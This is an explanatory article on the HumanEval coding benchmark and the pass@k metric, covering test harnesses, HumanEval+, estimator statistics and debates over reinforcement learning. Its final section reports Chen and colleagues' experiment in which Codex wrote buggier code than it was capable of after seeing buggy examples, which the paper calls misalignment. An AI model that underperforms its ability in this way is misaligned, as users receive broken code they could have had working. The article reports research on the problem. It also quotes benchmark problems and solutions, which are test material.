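# HumanEval and the pass@k metric

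## HumanEval and what its tests count as correct code

HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of 164 short programming problems in Python, for testing language models that write code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that presented its code model Codex. For each problem, the model receives the opening lines of a function and a description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. Software then runs the finished function on a handful of inputs and counts it as correct only if every output is right. The paper also introduced the usual way to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reported an early experiment in which a language model wrote worse code than it could.

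### Codex and the need for new problems

Codex was a family of GPT models, neural networks that predict the next fragment of a text. The largest had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Chen and colleagues started from models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on code. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. Starting from models trained on ordinary text shortened training but, to their surprise, did not improve the final model. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers. The name Codex now also refers to a cloud-based coding agent, which OpenAI mentioned in a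 note added in May 2025 to its web page for the paper, *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021).

Existing exercises were unsuitable for testing a model trained on so much of GitHub, which contains many of their solutions. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and those problems made up part of APPS, a rival benchmark of the time. So OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote their own problems by hand. Chen and colleagues said that nobody had copied the problems from existing sources by program, but did not promise that every problem was new. The protection was also temporary, since OpenAI warns in HumanEval's dataset card that later collections of GitHub code will probably include the benchmark.

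### Judging a program by what it does

When Codex appeared, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common metric was BLEU, a machine translation score that rises with the number of short word sequences the two texts share. Such a score can be low for a correct program that is written differently from the reference, and high for a program that fails because of one wrong comparison operator.

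HumanEval measures functional correctness instead, judging a program by what it does when run. It uses unit tests, small checks that run a function on a given input and compare the output with the expected one. Programmers already judge each other's code this way, which Chen and colleagues thought was perhaps the most convincing reason to adopt the method. They also checked whether BLEU could distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They scored all the HumanEval answers that the 12-billion-parameter Codex had produced at one fairly varied sampling setting against the reference solutions written for the benchmark, then plotted the scores of passing and failing programs separately. In the four randomly chosen problems shown, the two curves overlap heavily. Since a failing program must behave differently from the reference on at least one input, this overlap suggests that a higher BLEU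 score may not mean more working programs.

That reasoning relies only on failed tests. A single failure proves a program wrong if the test is sound, but passing doesn't prove that the program is correct on untested inputs.

### From docstring to verdict

One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print with sample answers is a function called `longest`. The prompt contains the signature (the function's name and the kinds of input and output) and a docstring, the plain-language description at the top of a Python function. The function takes a list of strings and should return the longest. If several tie, it should return the first of them, and for an empty list it should return Python's "nothing" value, `None`. The docstring includes small examples: for the list `['a', 'b', 'c']` the right answer is `'a'`. One of Codex's answers needed a single line:

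```python
return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None
```

Codex generated its completions without access to the tests. OpenAI stores each problem as five fields: an identifier, the prompt, the reference solution, the test code and the name of the function to call. The evaluation software joins the prompt, the model's completion and the test code into one program, adds a line that calls the tests on the new function, and runs the program. Each test is an assertion, a statement that stops the program if it is false. The completion passes if the program reaches the end and otherwise gets no credit.

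The paper shows eight answers to `longest`, of which three passed. The failures look reasonable at a glance. One sorts the strings by length and takes the last, which gives `'c'` for `['a', 'b', 'c']` because all three strings have the same length. Another mistakenly sorts them alphabetically. The other three failures crash on an empty list.

The problems vary widely in difficulty. In a single attempt, the largest Codex model succeeded 90% of the time at adding 1 to every number in a list, 17% at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% at undoing a simple letter-shuffling code. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted 9.6, but the average falls to 7.3 without four problems that each have about a hundred randomly generated checks. At least one problem has only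 one test.

The first results, from 2021, are for one attempt per problem (pass@1), with each problem worth about 0.6 percentage points. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model, solved essentially none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%, and the largest Codex solved 28.8%. A Codex with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, so the training data mattered more here than size. Chen and colleagues then trained Codex further on standalone functions known to work, which had the same form as the test problems. This version, Codex-S, solved 37.7%.

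### How the harness can move a score

A harness is the software that prompts the model, cuts off its output, runs the code against the tests and counts the passes. It has to cut off the output because a model trained to continue text does not stop at the end of a function, but goes on to write more functions and statements. Chen and colleagues therefore ended each answer as soon as Codex began a new unindented line with a stop sequence such as `def`, `class`, `print`, `if` or a comment sign.

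The tests also need a time limit, since a faulty program may loop forever. The original default was three seconds for all the tests of a problem together. A model trained on public repositories may reproduce malicious code or write a program that deletes files by accident, so OpenAI ran every answer in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It used gVisor, which puts an emulated layer between the program and the host machine, and firewall rules that blocked almost all network traffic. OpenAI's public repository, *human-eval*, does not include that sandbox. OpenAI disabled the line that executes generated code so that users have to read a safety warning before they switch it on. The README also warns that correct programs may fail if the machine runs short of memory.

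Chat models added a new difficulty. A base model, trained only to continue text, simply writes the next line of the function. A chat model may reply with an explanation and put the code somewhere inside it, and the harness then has to find the code. Several scores have changed because of slips at this stage or a neighbouring one:

- In August 2022 Muennighoff (2022), in *Correct HumanEval scores*, revised the published results of the open model BLOOM, because the earlier evaluation had left the model's end-of-text marker in the code.
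- EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used harness, corrected the chat version of its *HumanEval* task three times in 2025. One of the corrections fixed a bug in locating the block of code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, the maintainers also had to bring the result for one Llama model into line with the official score.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models the same 164 problems, with the stricter tests described below, under 27 combinations of output format, assigned role and urgent wording. GPT-4o's score ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with no added instructions and 91.5% under the best combination. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that a fixed output format suits a model that reasons before it answers, but their software also extracts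 code differently for each format, so part of the gain may come from more reliable extraction. They also report that failing to convert escaped line breaks in JSON output reduces pass rates to nearly zero. A difference of a few points between scores from different harnesses is therefore weak evidence about the models.

OpenAI's repository remains the reference implementation, but others now maintain the tools in current use. EleutherAI released *lm-eval 0.4.12* in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's version, *HumanEval* in Inspect Evals, runs the code in a Docker container by default, adds a short instruction for chat models and draws five answers per problem. Its latest listed change was in February 2026. EvalPlus, which grew out of Liu and colleagues' work, supplies the stricter tests and uses different prompts for base and chat models. Its latest release was in October 2024.

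### A wrong function that passed every test

Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, each once and in sorted order. Liu and colleagues show that ChatGPT's function found the common elements and sorted them, then in its last line converted the sorted list to a set, a Python type that removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order. The duplicates were already gone, so the conversion was unnecessary and could undo the sorting.

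The code still passed every original test. Two of them expect the answers `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, and standard Python stores small whole numbers like these in a set in ascending order. The code fails when the input `[6, 8, 1]` is given twice. The answer should be `[1, 6, 8]`, but Python puts 8 in the first slot of a small set, so it comes out before the other numbers.

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to find such failures systematically. It keeps the 164 problems but tests solutions more thoroughly.

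1. They rewrote and tested the reference solutions, since every later step depends on them.
2. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution of a problem with some existing test inputs and asked for difficult new ones. This produced about 30 seed inputs per problem.
3. A program altered the seeds at random while respecting their type. It raised or lowered a whole number by 1, removed or repeated an item in a list, repeated or cut part of a string, and fed valid results back into the pool for further alteration. The target was 1,000 additional inputs per problem, within an hour.
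4. For 83 of the problems they wrote contracts, conditions that an input must meet, such as `n > 0`. Inputs that break a contract drop out, because a function cannot fairly fail on a case that the task never covered.
5. Each remaining input goes to the model's function and to the corrected reference solution, and the two outputs must agree.

The result averages 764.1 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues also replaced the time limit. On each test, the code may take up to four times as long as the reference solution, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer.

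They then tested 26 models. The table gives results from 2023 for one answer per problem, with the model always taking its most likely next token.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder (15 billion parameters) | 34.1% | 29.3% |

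GPT-4 failed 20 of the 145 problems it had apparently solved, and ChatGPT failed 16 of 120. The answers were the same in both columns, so the whole drop comes from errors that the original tests missed.

Liu and colleagues also stress that rankings changed. Both CodeLlama models overtake ChatGPT in the table, and two pairs of smaller models swap places. The extra tests clearly lowered the scores, but the evidence that they changed the rankings is much weaker. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT on HumanEval+ by only two problems, and when Liu and colleagues estimated pass@1 from many varied samples instead of a single answer, none of the four pairs changed order.

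A small number of well-chosen tests provides most of the improvement. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced version with 16.1 tests per problem, close to its 76.2% on the full set. Those tests were chosen largely because they exposed wrong answers from other models. When tests were chosen only to cover every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. A few more tests per problem in the original HumanEval could have caught most of these errors, but choosing them would have required knowing which mistakes to test for.

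### Errors in the reference solutions

While rewriting the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the originals, 11% of the set. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were needlessly slow. Problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, contains the neatest example. One line should reject impossible days in April, June, September and November:

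```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30     # the reference solution
(month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30   # how Python reads it
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)   # what the author meant
```

Python binds `and` more tightly than `or`, so the line rejects day 31 in every month. By this function 31 December 1999 never happened.

The 18 errors probably affected the original scores less than one might expect from their number. For nearly all problems, HumanEval checks the output of a model's code against expected values written into the tests, not against the reference solution. The original tests for problem 124 didn't expose the error in its date check, so a model could pass whether it wrote the check correctly or repeated the mistake. A faulty reference solution does far more harm in HumanEval+, where it supplies the expected answers for hundreds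 of inputs. EvalPlus's release notes list further repairs to the corrected set's contracts, inputs or reference solutions in four successive versions, and problem 32 appears in three of them.

### What more tests cannot settle

Even 764 inputs are only a sample, and covering every input would require a formal proof. Liu and colleagues consider a general tool for such proofs out of reach. The tests also check only output and running time, so an unreadable or insecure function can still pass.

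Unclear tasks cause a different problem. Docstrings often leave open which inputs are legal or how to handle unusual ones, so a capable model may fail because it chose a reading the benchmark's author did not intend. One problem in Chen and colleagues' appendix asks for the "sum of the first k element that has at most two digits". Its example is a list that begins 111, 21, 3, 4000, 5, 6, with k equal to 4. Read literally, the sentence asks for the sum of the first four numbers with at most two digits, 21, 3, 5 and 6, which is 35. The example gives 24, so the task is evidently to add only the numbers among the first four that have at most two digits, 21 and 3. A model that follows the literal wording therefore fails, and adding more tests based on the intended reading would not change that.

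The same problem has a second ambiguity that the example does not resolve. One answer that passed counts the characters in a number's printed form, including the minus sign, so it treats −12 as having three digits. Whether that is a bug depends on how "digits" is defined. The contracts in HumanEval+ can exclude a disputed input, but they cannot show which answer a user would have wanted.

Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, tried to count such faults by reading 132 of the 164 prompts. They found spelling or grammar errors in 17.4%, an unclear description in 1.5% and a wrong example in 1.5%. These counts involve judgement. They class `longest` as having a wrong example because the line after the empty-list call is blank where they expect `None`, but an interactive Python session prints nothing for `None`, so the blank line is accurate. When they repaired the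 prompts, some models improved and others got worse. That result is hard to use because they measured StarCoder at 3.5% on the original Python prompts, while Liu and colleagues measured 32.2% at the same temperature (the setting that controls how varied the samples are). A gap that large is more likely to come from the harness than from the wording of the docstrings.

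## pass@k: the chance that one of k attempts succeeds

A model that samples its output at random can fail a problem on the first attempt and solve it on the fifth. pass@k accounts for this by measuring the probability that at least one of k independently sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems.

Chen and colleagues credit the metric to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, and describe it as drawing k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passes. The original metric was slightly different. Kulal and colleagues were translating line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++, and they reported a "success rate at B", the share of programs their system got right within B trials. The system had several candidate translations for each line and tried the combinations from most to least probable, so the trials were not independent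 samples. It checked each combination it tried against public tests, then submitted one program to be scored on hidden tests. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same kind of budget on the same data.

### Estimating it from more than k samples

The simple method is to generate k samples for each problem and record 1 if any of them passes and 0 if none does. This estimate is unbiased because a 1 occurs with exactly the probability being estimated, so the average over many repetitions equals the true value. But it is noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1 and a second run may reverse the result.

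Chen and colleagues instead draw n programs per problem, with n = 200 in their paper, and count the number c that pass. Now imagine picking k of those n programs at random, without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures. The chance that a selection contains at least one pass is therefore

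```
1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

and the average of this over all problems is the benchmark's pass@k. If fewer than k programs failed, every selection includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model writes five programs, two of them pass, and k is 2. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

The shorter formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed pass rate, is flawed because it corresponds to drawing programs with replacement. The same failure can be drawn twice and wrongly counted as a new attempt. Here the formula gives 0.64.

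To see which formula is biased, suppose a model's true chance of success is 0.5 and n and k are both 2. The true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75.

| Passing programs out of two | Probability | Codex estimator | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Chen and colleagues found that the shorter formula still underestimates pass@k when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples would report a higher score for the same model.

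### Why the estimator is unbiased

If a model passes a single attempt with true probability p, any particular selection of k programs will all fail with probability (1−p)^k, because the attempts are independent. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) averages over every such selection, so its expected value is also (1−p)^k, even though the selections overlap.

Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of passes, c, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated coin flips, so the mean of the fraction is a sum over i, the possible values of c. Terms with i above n−k are zero because they leave fewer than k failures to select.

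```
  Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)      for i = 0 to n−k
= Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
= (1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
= (1−p)^k
```

The first step uses the identity C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n−k, i). Both sides count the ways to put i of the n programs in one pile and k in another. The sum on the third line covers the probabilities of every possible number of passes among n−k attempts, so it equals 1, which leaves (1−p)^k. Subtracting (1−p)^k from 1 gives the true pass@k.

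Computing the fraction directly is awkward, because C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves a product of c ordinary numbers:

```
1 − (1 − k/(n−c+1)) · (1 − k/(n−c+2)) · … · (1 − k/n)
```

For the model with two passes in five, this is 1 − (1 − 2/4)(1 − 2/5), again 0.70.

### An average pass rate is not enough

A model's overall pass@k is the average of its estimated pass@k on each problem. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula gives a different result. For example, if a model solves one problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, its average pass@1 is 0.50. With two attempts, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.19, which average 0.59. Applying the formula to the average pass@1 would instead give 1 − (1 − 0.50)² = 0.75.

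The error can be large on real benchmarks. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts each would have solved about 97%. The measured pass@10 was 46.8%, because more attempts add little on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

### How much noise is left

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the exact variance of the estimator for one problem. Two random selections of k programs may share some members, and the more they share, the more their results move together. If w(r) is the chance that two selections share exactly r programs, the variance is

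```
Σ w(r) · [(1−p)^(2k−r) − (1−p)^(2k)]      for r = 1 to k
```

With p = 0.5 and k = 2, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of the pass@k estimate is 0.43 from two samples and 0.035 from 200. Splitting the 200 samples into 100 separate pairs would give 0.043. So most of the improvement comes from drawing more samples, and the rest from reusing each sample in many pairs.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) approximate the variance of a pass@k estimate as k²(1−p)^(2k−2) · p(1−p)/n. Under this approximation, a larger k nearly removes the noise on problems the model often solves and increases it on those it rarely solves. They used pass@16 to get steadier readings from models still in training, and measured how consistently HumanEval scores rose with training on a scale where 1 means that every later version scored higher. Replacing pass@1 with pass@16 raised this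 figure from 0.13 to 0.37 for one model and from 0.27 to 0.61 for another, but left a third model at about 0.37. Some of the gain may come from averaging over many samples rather than from the larger k.

More attempts per problem also can't make up for a small number of problems. In an artificial example with 20 problems and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu calculate that treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure is 0.073 if the aim is to predict performance on other problems of the same kind.

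### Temperature depends on k

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Raising the temperature makes the programs more varied but individually less likely to be correct. The variety helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to succeed. At temperature zero, all 100 programs would be identical, so pass@100 would equal pass@1.

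| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex (300 million) | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex (2.5 billion) | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Chen and colleagues chose the temperature separately for pass@1 and pass@100, so a user who samples at one temperature should not expect to match both scores. They report the largest model's pass@100 as 70.2% in the abstract but 72.31% in the results table, a difference of three or four problems.

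Codex-S, the version with further training on standalone functions, did worse on a single attempt at a high temperature. It scored 32.2% at temperature 0.8, compared with its headline score of 37.7%. The higher score probably comes from temperature zero, which Chen and colleagues say they used for the pass@1 of Codex-S, although a figure caption in the paper gives 0.8 for all samples.

Other sampling choices involve the same trade-off. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. It proves that fixing only the words the model is most confident about limits the variety of the whole output. Two rules for choosing which words to fix gave one model nearly the same pass@1 on HumanEval, 73.2% and 72.5%, but with repeated attempts it scored 95.0% and 90.5%.

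### Who picks the right program?

With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems, but someone still has to pick out a passing program from the 100. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is like having an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples, whereas a programmer using autocomplete has no tests and wants to see one suggestion.

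They therefore tried choosing without the tests. The best rule was to pick the program with the highest mean log-probability, a measure of how likely its tokens (fragments of text) were, on average, under the model. This solved 44.5% of the problems, against 37.7% for a single sample. Using the sum instead of the mean could do slightly worse than choosing at random, presumably because each extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs. They also trained a model to write docstrings from code, and used it to pick the program that made the original docstring most likely. This beat a random choice but not the mean log-probability.

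More than 30 points of the 77.5% depend on having a checker. Large values of k also give a lot of credit for rare luck. For example, a model that fails a problem 99 times in 100 has a pass@100 of 63% on it. Where the tests are weak, more attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass.

One argument for pass@k is that it measures how far search can get when a checker exists, as one often does in programming. Even an imperfect checker can provide most of the benefit of a perfect one, though it may need many samples. Problems in the APPS benchmark come with three worked examples in the task description. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and submitted one of the programs that passed. This solved 22.8% of introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for one unfiltered program and 25.0% for an oracle choosing among all 1,000.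 On interview-level problems, it solved 2.6%, compared with the oracle's 3.7%.

### When every attempt has to succeed

A user who can't check the output, or whose agent acts on it directly, cares instead about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu trace this metric to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to customers. Its unbiased estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-attempt selections that contain only passes. For the model with two passes in five attempts, one of the ten possible pairs contains two passes, so pass^2 is 0.10, while pass@2 is 0.70.

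The two measures both equal the ordinary pass rate at k = 1, then move in opposite directions as k grows. A high pass@k is therefore not evidence that a model is reliable.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training clearly raises pass@1. Researchers have used pass@k at large k to argue over whether it also teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve more often the problems it could already solve sometimes.

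Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after such training. The trained models led at small k, but the originals caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and generally overtook them. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
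|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Code followed the same pattern, both on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench that Yue and colleagues list, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. The trained model's less varied output explains part of the gap. Raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's helped a little but did not close the gap. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised pass@k at every k, so the metric can detect a real increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

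Throughout Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, the trained model's large lead over the original at k = 1 nearly vanishes by k = 256. They conclude that the original model sets the limit on what the trained one can do. Their data don't fully support this, because one of the algorithms, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the original at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. Milletarì and Kundu add the logical point that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds" what it can do after training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the original.

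Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that in mathematics pass@k can credit a model for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, and that more attempts give it more chances to do so. This concern is serious for AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because blind guessing would score about 64% at k = 1,024. Wen and colleagues count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and use that smaller count in place of c in the Codex estimator. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 all the way to k = 1,024. It showed no gain on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, and little on two easier sets.

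This is decent evidence that the original models' late catch-up is partly luck, but it depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose repeated verdicts sometimes conflicted. Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest problems that a base model got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 from AIME 2024. The objection is also much weaker for code, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

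Other results point both ways:

- Wen and colleagues cite the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained on mathematics and code, who reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench.
- *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their lead up to k = 16. That is too few attempts to test a claim about hundreds.
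- Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on about 500 office tasks. pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points depending on the type of task. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost gone, while pass^k improved more noticeably.

For most of these models, training seems mainly to have increased how often they produce solutions they could already produce before. The exceptions rule out a general law, and results from models of up to 32 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger training runs.

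### Comparing agents

For an agent, one attempt is a whole session of reading files, running commands and editing code, so researchers often run each task only once. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) show in *Pdb or Not to Be* that a single run can be misleading. They gave one coding agent a command shell and another an interactive debugger, and ran each three times on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In single runs, each agent solved tasks the other missed, which suggests that a team of both would do better.

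To test this, they defined pass_X@k, the chance that at least one of k different agents succeeds when each makes one attempt. If agent m passes c_m of its n runs on a task, the estimate is 1 minus the product of the failure rates (1 − c_m/n). It needs no correction for repeated draws because each agent contributes only one. With Nemotron-3-Ultra as the model, one shell run plus one debugger run solved 60.3% of tasks, and two shell runs solved 62.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 60.0% and 64.7%. Most of the apparent specialisation was variation between runs.

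## Misalignment in Codex: writing worse code than the model could

A model may fail a HumanEval task because it lacks the skill to solve it, or it may have the skill and still write bad code. Chen and colleagues call the first case incompetence and the second misalignment. They were looking for problems that would persist or grow as models improved, and expected misalignment to be one.

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to be misaligned in this way because it learned to predict the next piece of code in GitHub files, where a file with some bugs probably has more further down. The most likely continuation of buggy code is therefore more buggy code, even if the model could write correct code. They predicted the same for insecure and biased code, and thought Codex would add some flaws even after a fairly good prompt.

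### A definition without intentions

Researchers had informally called a model "intent aligned" if it intends to do what its user wants. It was unclear to Chen and colleagues how far Codex could be said to have intentions, so they wrote a definition that relies on what a model outputs and can be made to output. A model is misaligned if four conditions hold:

1. The user would prefer output A.
2. The model gives output B.
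3. The model is capable of giving A.
4. The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned in some other way.

A model counts as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, editing the network, or training it further on far less data than it had originally. The idea is that these methods bring out an ability the model already has. A model also counts as having a skill if it can do another task that requires the skill. Codex-S is Codex with extra training, and it scores higher than Codex. The extra training used less than a tenth as many tokens as Codex's training on code, so by this standard Codex could presumably have solved some of the problems it got wrong.

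### Three solved examples before the task

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used a version of HumanEval with 158 problems. They took the first 30 in alphabetical order of function name and wrote a subtly buggy solution for each. They put three of these problems, with solutions, before a different problem for Codex to solve. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Other prompts had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The temperature was 0.2 throughout.

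One of the buggy examples should put the letters of each word in order and leave the words where they are:

```python
" ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])   # buggy: sorts s, the whole text
" ".join(["".join(sorted(list(i))) for i in s.split(" ")])   # correct: sorts i, one word
```

The two versions differ by one letter. The buggy one works for any single word, including two of the three examples in its docstring, but fails on the third, "Hello World!!!".

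Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code helped a little. The paper shows these results only as a graph without printed values. The released test material, OpenAI's *code-align-evals-data* (2021), contains the tasks but no scores.

Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, which Chen and colleagues count as further evidence that it was writing below its ability. But correct examples may help just by making the expected format clear. Their definition is so broad that, if the fourth condition also holds, any new prompt that raises a model's score would mean the model was misaligned under the old one.

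### Confusion or imitation?

Buggy examples might confuse Codex. If a prompt looks unlike anything in the training data, a model may be unable to write good code after it, and the third condition fails. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and call such a case a robustness failure. They think robustness failures explain little of the result because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to be common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos in code that still compiles.

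This is a reasonable reply for the word-sorting example. It is less convincing for another buggy solution in the paper, which ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`, a syntax error in Python. A control with strange but correct code would have been a stronger answer, as would a check on whether Codex's new bugs resembled those in the prompt, but the paper reports neither. OpenAI released a separate set of robustness tasks, but the paper's appendix on alignment gives no results for them.

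*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) provides some outside support for imitation. It reports that Codex shifted its output towards anchors (material in the prompt that suggests an answer) and favoured outputs that resembled frequent training examples.

For the fourth condition, Chen and colleagues assumed but did not test that a little further training would teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. That is probably true, but detecting the instruction is easier than knowing which code would satisfy it. The released material includes more direct tests, in which the model has to name the line that contains a bug or follow instructions about what to write, but the appendix gives no scores for these either.

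Later work suggests that code models contain some information about which code is wrong. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, used a model's token probabilities to guess which line of an unfinished HumanEval solution they had altered, and were right about 82% of the time. The fragments were short, so random guesses would also have been right fairly often. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, found that some probability measures favoured the corrected version of a line even in models that usually wrote the buggy one.

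The language used to describe misalignment is also disputed. The paper says informally that a misaligned system "chooses" not to do a task, and Rohin Shah, summarising it in the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that such systems "know" how to help but aren't "motivated" to. A reader objected that a model trained to find the likeliest continuation is working as intended when it follows buggy code with more buggy code. Shah replied that what matters is whether the system solves the user's problem, whatever it was trained for. The experiment doesn't depend on this dispute, because the four conditions can be checked without deciding whether Codex has motives. Chen and colleagues put the loaded words in quotation marks and concede that their definition has "various problems and subtleties", which they don't list.

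### Finishing a function that already has a bug

Dinh and colleagues ran a related test with the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. They took reference solutions to 107 HumanEval problems, reversed one operator in each, such as changing `+` to `-`, and cut the code off somewhere after the change, which gave 1,896 fragments. One fragment comes from `below_zero`, which reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. A model could still complete the function correctly by checking whether the balance rises above zero.

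The table gives pass@1 for two families of open code models. The last column is the score after a buggy start as a share of the score after a correct one.

| Model | Correct start | No start | Buggy start | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 42.3 | 1.6% |
| CodeGen (2 billion) | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 51.8 | 5.6% |
| InCoder (1 billion) | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 40.6 | 1.2% |
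| InCoder (6 billion) | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 49.6 | 2.0% |

All four models did worse when given a buggy start to the solution than when given no start at all, so they were writing below their ability. The effect also appeared with real mistakes from programming contests, where pass@1 fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

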